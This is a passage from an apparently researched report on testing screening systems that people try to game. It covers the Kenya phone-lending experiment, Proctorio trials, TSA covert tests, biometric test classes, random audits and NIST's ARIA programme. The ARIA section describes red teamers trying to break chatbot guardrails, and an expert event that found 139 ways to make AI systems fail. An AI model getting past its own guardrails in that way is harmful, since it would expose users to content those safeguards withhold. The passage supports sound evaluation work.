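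Retraining settles on a stable rule if people react weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction by how much the data change when the rule changes slightly, then multiply it by a number that depends on the shape of the error measure. If the product, *ρ*, is less than 1 and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved, each round shrinks the distance to the stable rule to at most *ρ* times its previous value. With *ρ* = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000. Under the same conditions, the stable rule is also close to the optimal one if people react only slightly. If *ρ* is 1 or more, retraining is not guaranteed to settle. A larger stake gives people more reason to react, so a system that settles in a low-stakes pilot may not settle after launch.

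Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding a stable rule by any method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such an equilibrium. This is a worst-case result, and many practical problems may be easier. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable rule in more cases.

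A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how misleading the usual accuracy figures can be. Their rule used three behaviours, and the best predictor was also the easiest to fake. Half of the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the other half. The researchers chose these conditions to make the problem severe.

| Rule | Average squared error on training data | Average squared error once people respond |
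|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After 1 retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After 2 retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| After 1,001 retrainings | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Gaming-aware rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Each retrained rule fitted the data from the previous round well but failed when people responded to it. The rule that performed best in use, by far, had the worst training error, so a developer who compared the rules on data collected before people responded would have rejected it.

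The researchers calculated this gaming-aware rule by including the expected shift, *β*/*c*, when they fitted the weights. The easily faked behaviour had a weight of 0.29, compared with 3.01 in the standard rule. At a weight of 3.01, the better gamers could raise their scores by about 91 points and the others by about 9. At 0.29, neither group could gain as much as one point.

### The Kenya experiment

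Björkegren and colleagues then tested gaming-aware rules on people, which they believe nobody had done before. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones, working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps they opened and the battery level.

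The app imitated digital lenders that use such data to decide who gets a loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead. Ground truth came mostly from a survey and tests that participants took when they enrolled.

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could measure their natural behaviour, *x*. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen rate for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Because the rate was random, any consistent difference in behaviour between people on high and low rates was due to the payment. Dividing the change in behaviour by the rate gives an estimate of 1/*c*.

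The estimated difficulty of changing each behaviour matched common sense. The number of texts sent was easier to change than the number of calls made, which was easier to change than the number of calls received. Paying an extra US cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate was imprecise. Paying an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as assumed in the model, but people responded less when the app took money away.

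People also differed in their ability to game the system. Someone at the 90th percentile could do it about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. People who called themselves skilled with technology had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

#### Paying people to look like high earners

In the last stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as belonging to a certain group. One week a participant might earn more by seeming to have a high income, and another week by seeming intelligent or married. The pooled results include eight such targets.

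The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a standard or a gaming-aware rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that picks a few good predictors and doesn't account for gaming. Both types of rule used at most three behaviours, so that people could read the rules on a small screen. The researchers also randomised whether participants saw the rule. Those who did got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn. The others knew only the target and the maximum reward.

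For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents per call made, subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.065 cents per text received. The gaming-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents, but reduced the penalty for sent texts to 0.107 cents. It gave no weight to received texts and used evening texts, which were harder to change.

Using the estimated costs, *β*/*c* predicts that someone facing the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call. Participants who saw the rule sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls on average. The change in texts fits the model and the change in calls doesn't, but neither was clearly different from zero, so both are weak evidence.

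The main outcome was how far each payment was from what the participant should have received given their true income, intelligence or other characteristic. The researchers squared these errors, averaged them and took the square root. Pooled over all the targets, the results were:

| | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, no incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
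| Actual error, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison. The error was $3.66 in the weeks without incentives, but the small rise from there to $3.78 could reflect different weeks or participants as well as gaming.

Among participants who saw the rule, the gaming-aware version had 11% lower error than the standard one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have arisen by chance. If a lender had switched from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed gaming-aware one, its error would have risen by 9.3% rather than 23%.

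#### How much the experiment can support

The model greatly overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rule. It predicted that the rule's error would more than double, to $7.78, but the error rose to only $4.64. The prediction for the gaming-aware rule was much closer. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes overestimated how badly standard rules would perform, and suggest that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game rather than by predicting the damage exactly. The model ranked the disclosed rules fairly well, so a developer could reasonably use it to choose between rules, but should not report its predicted error as if it were a field result.

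The exaggeration may arise because the model assumes more gaming always brings more money, while the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings. People may also be worse at gaming than the model assumes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), people responded to a scoring rule by spending a limited budget on changing their features. They tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, especially when there were many features or the weights were very uneven.

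Such mistakes don't always help the organisation that uses the rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that it can end up worse off if qualified people misjudge what they need to do and fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) responds to such evidence with a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

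The phone data were also poor predictors to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence between participants. A rule that weak reduces the error by less than 2% compared with paying everyone the same amount. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how quickly gaming would ruin a system that was accurate at the start.

Average payments for disclosed rules were under $4 a week, close to the typical digital loan in Kenya (about $4.80) but tiny compared with the value of a job or permission to enter a country. In the model, a reward ten times as large produces a shift ten times as large, but nobody knows whether real behaviour would follow that pattern. The participants were recruited and had agreed to be studied, although they used their own phones in their everyday lives. By the definitions used here, the study falls between a laboratory test and a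 field test.

According to the appendix, the researchers also preferred targets for which the standard and gaming-aware rules differed enough, a criterion missing from their registered plan. This probably favoured targets that were easier to game, so the 23% rise and the gaming-aware rule's advantage might both be smaller for a typical target.

Many participants had also had practice, because the study had paid them in earlier weeks to change the same behaviours that the final rules used. Among people who had never received such payments, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did not raise it. But the hidden figure is imprecise (standard error $0.45), so it does not show that disclosure is harmless when people have had no practice. When the rules were disclosed to this group, the gaming-aware rule still had a lower error than the standard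 one, at $4.11. The evidence that gaming-aware rules help is therefore firmer than the evidence on how much disclosure raises error.

#### Measuring the cost of gaming elsewhere

Developers of other screening systems could also pay people to change one behaviour at a time. A team testing a lie detector could offer to pay some volunteers to look away from a picture and others to keep their voices low, varying the amounts at random. The results would show which measurements people can control, and how much that control varies from person to person, before anyone used the system at a border. They would still only approximate how hard it is for people with months to prepare to change their behaviour.

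Most travellers and loan applicants go through a system only once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks. To see whether this mattered, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly redid their analysis with one randomly chosen incentivised week per person. Averaged across these runs, the new cost estimates were almost identical to the originals, with a correlation of 0.9987. Estimates from any single run would be less reliable, particularly for differences between people.

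Asking people to guess how others would change their behaviour is cheaper than running an experiment, but less accurate. The researchers asked 171 people, including experts and online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations where the rules were disclosed, a rule based on these guesses predicted income clearly better than the standard rule, but made almost no difference for intelligence. If an experiment is impossible, a survey might be good enough to identify the most easily faked behaviours.

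A common alternative is to leave out everything that seems easy to fake. In Kenya, this would have removed average battery level, which was easy to change but among the best predictors. The gaming-aware method can keep such a behaviour but give it less weight.

### Hiding the rule or disclosing it

Organisations often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming, and the Kenya experiment suggests that this can work for a while. People who did not know the rule had to guess which behaviour the app rewarded, and often guessed wrong. When the rule was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the rules went in the direction that earned more money, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to rely on individually, but the overall difference is large.

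Each challenge lasted only a week, though, and a real system may stay in use for years. Hardt and colleagues warn that a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out by watching whom it accepts. Björkegren and colleagues retell a case, reported by Bloomberg in 2015, in which a fraudster did this to a digital lender. He used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of phone use, spent several months studying which ones got loans, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

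Secrecy also makes it harder for the organisation to predict how people will behave. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that people respond to what they believe the rule is, and an organisation that hides its rule does not know what they believe. A rule designed for people who understand it perfectly may perform badly with people who are guessing.

Whether disclosure helps depends on the setting. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing, reviews theoretical work in which disclosing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. It also cites *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), which found that secrecy can backfire when a system keeps learning from the people it classifies. Some organisations have little choice about disclosure, because European data protection law entitles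 people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

A trial that keeps the rule hidden mainly measures how the system will perform soon after launch. An evaluator can learn more by showing the rule to a random subset of subjects, as the Kenya study did. Their results suggest what would happen if the rule leaked, but not the worst case, since someone with a lot to gain could practise for much longer than a week. If the system is about as accurate for informed subjects as for the rest, the organisation loses little by publishing the rule. If it is much less accurate for them, its accuracy depends on keeping the rule secret, which the organisation may not be able to do.

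### Comparing applicants with volunteers

Hiring offers a more direct way to study how a stake changes people's answers, because applicants and volunteers can take the same test. An employer could give a personality questionnaire to job applicants, who have a reason to describe themselves as hard-working and calm, and to current employees, who have nothing to gain from it. Loan applicants also have a reason to give favourable answers. This is a problem for a lender that develops a questionnaire on existing borrowers, whose repayment record it knows, and then uses it to decide on new loans.

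A difference in average scores between applicants and current employees would not prove that applicants are faking, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age or ambition. Testing the same people before and after the hiring decision removes this problem, but the employer can usually retest only the people it hired, who may be the best fakers. Telling a randomly chosen group of applicants that their answers will not count would give a cleaner comparison, provided they believed it.

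Even a proven rise in the average score would not show whether the test had become less useful. As with Amina and Brian, an employer that picks the highest scorers would make the same choices if everyone exaggerated equally. To detect a change in the ranking, researchers need to follow individuals and compare how well scores predict job performance or repayment when people have a stake in the result and when they don't.

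Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse varied whether people expected an AI system or a human to assess them, and compared how they presented themselves. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes 12 studies with 13,342 participants, including real job applications and controlled online experiments.

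People who expected an AI assessor consistently stressed their analytical side and played down intuition. They did so because they believed AI valued analytical ability most, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse is a professor. The researchers' own account, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (American Association for Physician Leadership), adds that candidates also played down empathy and creativity. The researchers collaborated with Equalture, which sells game-based hiring tests.

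The candidates were acting on a guess about what AI looks for, much like the Kenyan participants who could not see the rule. An employer whose system rewarded creativity could reject creative people because they had hidden their creativity. The effect could also distort a developer's tests. A system trained on interviews with human recruiters would have learned from people who presented themselves differently from the candidates it will later assess.

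These experiments varied the assessor, so they do not show how much having a job at stake changes behaviour. They do show that the instructions to subjects can affect the result even when the questions and the reward stay the same. Researchers who compare applicants with volunteers therefore need to tell both groups the same thing about who or what will judge their answers.

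## Choosing a test, from role-play to live use

Evaluators can test a screening system in five main ways, listed below roughly in order of realism. One uses *covert testers*, people who pose as ordinary subjects and go through a live system for the evaluators.

| Design | Subjects | What they gain by passing | Is the truth known? | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed role-play | Volunteers told to cheat or be honest | Nothing | Yes | Low | Whether the system can separate the two groups when nobody has much reason to beat it |
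| Role-play with rewards | The same, with a prize for passing | A small prize | Yes | Low to moderate | How results change when people try harder |
| Covert testers | Staff or contractors posing as ordinary subjects | Professional credit at most | Yes, for the testers | Moderate to high | How often the whole checkpoint, staff included, stops a particular kind of attempt |
| Silent pilot | Ordinary subjects, whom the output cannot affect | Whatever they came for, but not through this system | Rarely | Moderate | How many people the system flags and how reliably it runs |
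| Live use with random assignment | Ordinary subjects, some screened by the system and some not | Whatever they came for | Partly | High | What difference the system makes |

The order is only rough because a test can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Covert testers face the real checkpoint and its staff, but they don't risk prison. A silent pilot is run on real travellers or applicants, but they have no reason to game a system that cannot affect them. Only live use gives real evaders a stake in the system's decision, but evaluators usually can't be sure who the evaders were.

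### Instructed role-play: an exam at Twente

Proctorio is a program that monitors students through their webcam, microphone and computer activity while they take an exam at home. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe how the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested it on 30 volunteers from its 720 computer science undergraduates. The university paid the volunteers, and their marks did not count. The researchers asked six students to cheat without getting caught, and let them choose their own methods and plan together. They asked another five to answer honestly but act nervous. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

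Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. Their review depended partly on the software, because they only spot-checked recordings it had scored as low risk.

The researchers also tried a more generous standard, based on another Dutch university's recommendation that staff always review the most suspicious 20% of recordings. With Proctorio's default settings, that group included one of the six cheats, about as many as staff would expect to find by picking a fifth of the students at random. The researchers then used their knowledge of who had cheated to look for settings that would expose each cheat, but no settings worked for three of the six.

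Bergmans and colleagues describe Proctorio's detection rate as "very close to zero". Six cheats are too few to establish that, since a system that caught a third of such cheats would still miss all six in about one test out of 11. The failed search for better settings is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the recordings of those three students contained too little information to reveal their cheating, however the software weighted it.

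The researchers acknowledge that real cheats might be more stressed and therefore easier to detect. But Proctorio did not flag the five students who acted nervous either, so nerves alone might not have exposed the cheats. A bigger limitation is that computer science students know more about computers than most people, and the researchers had asked the cheats to focus on technical methods. The experiment shows that skilled students can evade the software, but not how often ordinary students would.

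Instructed role-play also cannot measure deterrence, because the researchers have already decided who will cheat. Most of the Twente students thought monitoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare monitoring to a placebo that works because people believe in it. They cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell in which scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% on average after the courses introduced webcam monitoring. The drop could mean that many students had been cheating before, but it could also partly reflect anxiety, which is how Hylton and colleagues explained a 3% gap between monitored and unmonitored students in another study.

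When Motherboard reported on the Twente experiment, a Proctorio spokesperson pointed to three studies with larger samples. Those studies used surveys or statistical models, not controlled experiments, to estimate how much students cheat and what they think of monitoring. Such evidence can support a claim that monitoring discourages cheating, but showing that the software catches cheats requires testing it on students known to have cheated.

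Some tests can use people the system is meant to catch, so nobody has to play a part. The pupils in Australia's school trials of age checks, for example, really were children. Their true ages were known, but a child asked to stand in front of a camera for a researcher may not try to look older, as a child who wanted to get past the check might.

### Adding a reward

A prize gives volunteers a reason to try, but researchers have no agreed way to set one. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. The workers judged cases rather than trying to evade a system, but the experimenters also had to imitate serious consequences with small payments.

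Only 52 of the 97 papers mentioned a bonus. Twelve discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and eight did not mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

The bonuses also rewarded different things. One experiment paid $1 for taking part, plus $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of the answers right. Another paid five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one. Some researchers picked one answer at random and paid for it if it was correct, while others paid a bonus for completing a survey. A completion bonus may keep people from dropping out, but it gives them no reason to perform well.

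A few experiments varied participants' payment. One found that rewards affected how often people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model, though it tested only a small range of amounts. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that adding a $20 payment to a role-play makes it resemble a real border crossing.

Researchers can find out whether rewards matter by varying the prize at random and offering some participants nothing. Honest participants should have the same chance to win as evaders. If the detection rate falls as the prize rises from nothing to $20 and then to $100, evaders with far more to gain may be even harder to catch, although the trend might not continue. The Kenya experiment similarly used random payments to measure how easily people could change their phone use.

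If the prize makes no difference, it may have been too small, or participants may not have understood it. Kaur and colleagues found that only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers explained the payments to participants. Some researchers tested participants' understanding before the task began, which is an easy precaution.

### Covert testers at airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees passenger screening at about 440 US airports, regularly sends testers through checkpoints with guns or simulated bombs hidden in their clothes or bags. A tester gets through if the X-ray machine, the officer watching its screen or the officer doing the pat-down misses the item, so the test measures the whole checkpoint and not just the equipment.

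*Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Teams organised by local airport staff and teams sent by headquarters had run the same scenarios. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than the TSA's quality standard allowed. For checked baggage, the two sets of results were close enough to meet the standard.

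The most likely explanation is that checkpoint officers often knew when a local test was under way. At one airport, the auditors saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint, as he usually did. An officer at another airport told them that staff recognised the tests because the testers always used the same bag. Checked-baggage tests may have been less affected because testers do not have to walk past the screening officers, although this explanation is not in the audit.

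The TSA had already seen this problem in 2015, when a contractor repeated the local teams' tests and found that screeners did worse than when the local teams ran them. But at the time of the audit, the agency was still reporting the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

A separate TSA office took more care to keep its tests secret. It chose airports at random and told local managers only shortly before testing began. Its testers went through several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because word spreads quickly among staff. Testers could not return to the same airport for a set period, and the office discarded results from any officer it had already tested with the same item.

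Even a well-hidden test measures detection only for the attempts the testers choose to make. In the 2017 fiscal year, one of the TSA's two testing offices used 30 scenarios, only one of which involved the faster lane for pre-approved travellers. The agency's own risk assessment had listed 20 possible attacks through that lane. A good average over the 30 scenarios would have revealed little about a weakness in that lane.

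The government classifies the detection rates, so the public mostly learns about them from leaks. ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests run by the Department of Homeland Security. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source, when asked whether the failure rate in a later round was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." The lower rate does not show that screening improved, because the later tests may have been easier.

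Secrecy can also stop an agency from learning from a test. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department's inspector general completed another covert audit in November 2025, but the department allowed only 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, to see a key finding. The TSA had not formally responded by March 2026. The department and the TSA say they have taken all the recommended steps. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that they also cite more than 1,000 tests of their own. Given what GAO found, that number means little unless we know who ran the tests and whether the officers recognised them.

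Covert testing suits systems that inspect objects better than systems that measure people's reactions. A fake bomb looks the same on an X-ray whether or not the person carrying it is afraid. But a covert tester facing a lie detector has official permission and cannot go to prison, so they may be much calmer than a smuggler. Covert tests also can't measure the false alarm rate unless the evaluators send some testers through with nothing to hide.

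### Silent pilots and live trials

In a silent pilot, the system assesses everyone who comes through, but staff make their decisions as usual, without ever seeing its output. The Nogales pilot came close to this, although officers could see the kiosk's flags.

A silent pilot can measure the false alarm rate quite well without ground truth if evaders are known to be rare. Let *q* be the share of subjects flagged, with *b*, *d* and *f* again the base, detection and false alarm rates. Then

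*q* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

The detection rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the false alarm rate is between (*q* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) and *q*/(1 − *b*). If the system flags 10% of subjects (*q*) and 1% are evaders (*b*), the false alarm rate is between 9.1% and 10.1%. These data barely constrain the detection rate, because the system could have flagged all the evaders or none of them.

The false alarm rate may also rise after launch, once honest people know that the system could get them refused. A low rate in a silent pilot is encouraging, but a high rate is more informative, because a system that flags too many honest people before they have a reason to fear it is unlikely to be usable after launch.

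In a live trial with random assignment, chance decides which people go through the new system and which go through the existing procedure, and staff act on the results of both. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so any consistent difference in outcomes comes from the system. Evaluators can compare waiting times, the number of honest people searched and the amount of contraband found. A system that leads to twice as many searches may turn up more contraband even if its flags are no better than random, so a fair comparison keeps the number of searches equal.

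The results also depend on what the evaluators randomise. If they assign each traveller to a lane on arrival, smugglers who have heard about the machine may avoid the crossing. Fewer smugglers then use either lane, so comparing the lanes misses the deterrent effect. Assigning whole crossings to the new or old system can capture deterrence, but smugglers may move to a crossing without the machine. The machine would then seem to have reduced smuggling when it had only moved it.

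### How biometric testers classify their tests

Biometric systems recognise people by physical features such as their face or fingerprints. Their testers use a three-way classification that Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, credit to Phillips and colleagues:

- A *technology evaluation* runs software on stored images or recordings. Anyone with the same data can repeat it exactly.
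- A *scenario evaluation* tests a complete system on recruited subjects in a simulated version of its intended use.
- An *operational evaluation* tests the system in its real setting on the people it is meant for.

The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), keeps this classification. It notes that operational results are not repeatable and that ground truth depends on what the evaluators can record. These limits may be why operational evaluations are uncommon. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007), the large majority of biometric tests are technology or scenario evaluations.

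Role-play is a scenario evaluation, while silent pilots and live trials are operational evaluations. None of the five designs is a technology evaluation, which uses stored recordings instead of having people interact with the system. The people in those recordings cannot respond to a new decision rule, so a technology evaluation cannot show whether people would game it.

Good operational results do not necessarily show a buyer that a system can withstand people trying to evade it. The 2021 standard explicitly leaves out error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system. The part of the standard on operational testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012), does not cover vulnerability testing either, so a face scanner could meet every requirement of such a test without anyone having tried to fool it.

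The classification is still useful for deciding the order of tests. The National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes how Walt Disney World, which has used biometrics since 1996, puts new devices through laboratory, technology, scenario and operational tests, in that order. Disney considers a supplier only if its device makes fewer errors and works faster than the existing system. Each stage costs more than the last, so testing in this order can eliminate weak devices at the less expensive stages.

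### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes deliberate attacks in Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), its scheme for testing chatbots and similar applications. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. *Model testing* checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, *red teaming* has people try to break its safeguards, and *field testing* looks at how people use it normally. These applications do not screen people, but a user who tries to get forbidden information past their *guardrails*, the rules about what they may reveal, resembles someone trying to evade a screening system.

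Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals that respected dietary needs, or give accurate travel advice. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Plot spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

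For model testing, NIST used 16 fixed prompts across the three tasks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red teamers came from a public contest, open to any adult living in the United States, in which 457 people enrolled. The organisers told the red teamers to make the guardrails fail. The field testers were told to imagine, for example, that they wanted to plan a meal, and could then chat for as long as they liked.

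Assessors annotated 508 conversations, and NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Each application had a different task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| | Travel advice | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | | | |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
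| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Guardrail violations only** | | | |
| Model testing | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

For each of the three applications, a different level of testing produced the highest overall score. A developer who had used only one level would have underestimated the risk for the other two. But the overall score combines several things, including how useful the answers were. The television application did worst in field testing largely because of the testers' own ratings. When only the assessors' ratings count, red teaming gives a slightly higher score than field testing for all three applications.

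The scores for guardrail violations are more relevant to evasion. Red teaming scored higher than field testing every time, as one would expect from people trying to cause violations. It also scored higher than the fixed prompts for two applications, but not for the meal planner, whose fixed prompts included awkward requests, such as a barbecue for someone with a nut allergy.

These results are only a rough guide. NIST published them as examples, without margins of error, and a few prompts could have changed a model-testing score considerably. Assessors also had difficulty deciding whether a guardrail had failed. In their initial judgements, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not tell in 111 cases.

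By the definitions used here, ARIA's field testing is closer to instructed role-play with ordinary users than to a field test, because the testers did not necessarily have a meal to cook or a journey to make. NIST refers to "pseudo-real world conditions". GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST stresses in the evaluation plan that ARIA is not a certification scheme.

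### Expert attackers or ordinary users

Experts can find serious weaknesses quickly. After the ARIA contest, the organisers held a two-day event with a team chosen from the 30 highest scorers, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* puts the number of participants at around 40 and reports they found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail. The government did not publish the results. The contest was an easy way to find good attackers, since the organisers did not have to guess beforehand who they would be.

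Human attackers who adapt as they go generally find more failures in chatbot safety filters than a fixed set of test prompts does. The same is probably true of screening systems, because people can try something new after a failed attempt.

Finding 139 failures does not show how often such failures happen in normal use. Evaluators need ordinary users to measure that. Ordinary users also reveal problems that experts may overlook, such as a confusing question that makes honest people look suspicious. NIST expects field testing to show what people encounter, how often it helps or harms them, and who is affected.

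The overall detection rate depends on how many evaders can do what the experts did. If that share is *s*, the rate is

*s* × (detection rate for experts) + (1 − *s*) × (detection rate for others).

Suppose a system catches 10% of expert evaders and 70% of the rest. If one evader in ten has expert skills or access to an expert's method, the system catches 64% overall. If half of them do, it catches 40%. Evaluators can't learn this proportion, *s*, from tests with expert attackers or ordinary volunteers, and it may rise after launch as people share or sell methods that work.

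The weight to give each kind of tester depends on how much harm a single evader can do. One bomb on an aircraft is a catastrophe, so airport security has to concentrate on the most capable attackers, even if they are rare. A university can tolerate a few very skilled cheats if the monitoring stops most of the others, so if it can run only one test, it would learn more from a large sample of ordinary students than from six computer scientists. It should still expect the computer scientists' methods to spread if students can easily copy them.

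## Finding out who was really deceiving

Evaluators of a field test have to find out for themselves who was deceiving, because smugglers and benefit cheats hide what they are doing from the evaluators as well as from the screening system. Whatever method the evaluators use, they will misjudge some people.

| Source of ground truth | Example | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical test | A urine test after questions about drugs | Shows whether someone took a drug, not whether they lied about it |
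| Records | Bank statements, birth certificates | May be out of date or belong to someone else, and miss anything off the books |
| Search | Opening a traveller's bag | Searchers overlook things, and may look harder if they already suspect someone |
| Confession | A suspect admits to a theft | Comes mostly from people the machine flagged, and is sometimes false |
| Later outcome | A borrower repays or defaults | Takes months or years, never arrives for rejected applicants, and can reflect bad luck |

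Evaluators should trust confessions least, because the machine can help produce them. Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) write in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* that police officers who say voice analysis works generally mean that a suspect confessed after hearing that the computer had caught a lie. Some suspects may have confessed to crimes they did not commit because they believed the software and decided they must have forgotten committing them. An evaluator who treated such a confession as ground truth would score the machine as correct when it was wrong.

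### Why checking only flagged people hides the misses

Most organisations investigate only the people a system flags, which hides the evaders who got through. Relying on confessions had much the same effect in the polygraph studies. Suppose 500 of 10,000 subjects are evaders, and a useless machine flags one subject in ten at random. Staff check everyone it flags, never make a mistake, and assume everyone else is honest.

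| Per 10,000 subjects | Truth | What staff record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaders flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Honest subjects flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Evaders passed | 450 | 0 |
| Honest subjects passed | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 9.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 90.5% |

In the records, the machine has caught every known evader. Collecting more data the same way would not help, because staff would record the same 50 successes whether the machine had let through no evaders or thousands.

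The remedy is a *random audit*, in which staff also check a random sample of the people the machine passed. If they check 900 of the 9,000, they should find about 45 evaders. Each person in the sample stands for ten, so the estimate for the whole group is 450, and the estimated detection rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. In general, suppose staff find *F* evaders among the flagged subjects, and *k* evaders in a random sample of *n* of the *U* unflagged subjects. The detection rate is then roughly

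*F* / (*F* + *Uk*/*n*).

If 5% of flagged people and 5% of the people in the audit turn out to be evaders, the flag doesn't help identify evaders. The audit has to be large when evaders are rare, since a small sample may contain none.

Staff need to check flagged people and those in the audit equally hard. Suppose the machine picks people at random and flags 10% of the evaders. If staff overlook half of the evaders in each group, the estimated detection rate is still 10%. But if they find 90% of the evaders among flagged people and only 45% of those in the audit, the estimate rises to 18%. The best protection is to keep staff from knowing whom the machine flagged. Evaluators also have to count the people who refuse a check, because evaders have more reason to refuse.

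### Urine tests in an Oklahoma jail

The jail experiment in which voice analysis caught about 15% of liars avoided the problem by asking everyone for a urine sample. Damphousse and colleagues interviewed men at the Oklahoma County Jail in February and March 2006, while officers were booking them in. The interviewers asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days, and cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours. 319 men answered and then gave a urine sample, in return for a candy bar.

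The team used two commercial programs, Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) for the first half of the study and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) for the second. The interviewers had taken each vendor's training course. Two months after the interviews ended, they began reading the programs' output and marking the answers that seemed deceptive. Experts who taught the vendors' courses did the same, and neither group saw the urine results.

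| Program and reader | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 20% of 81 | 10% of 763 |
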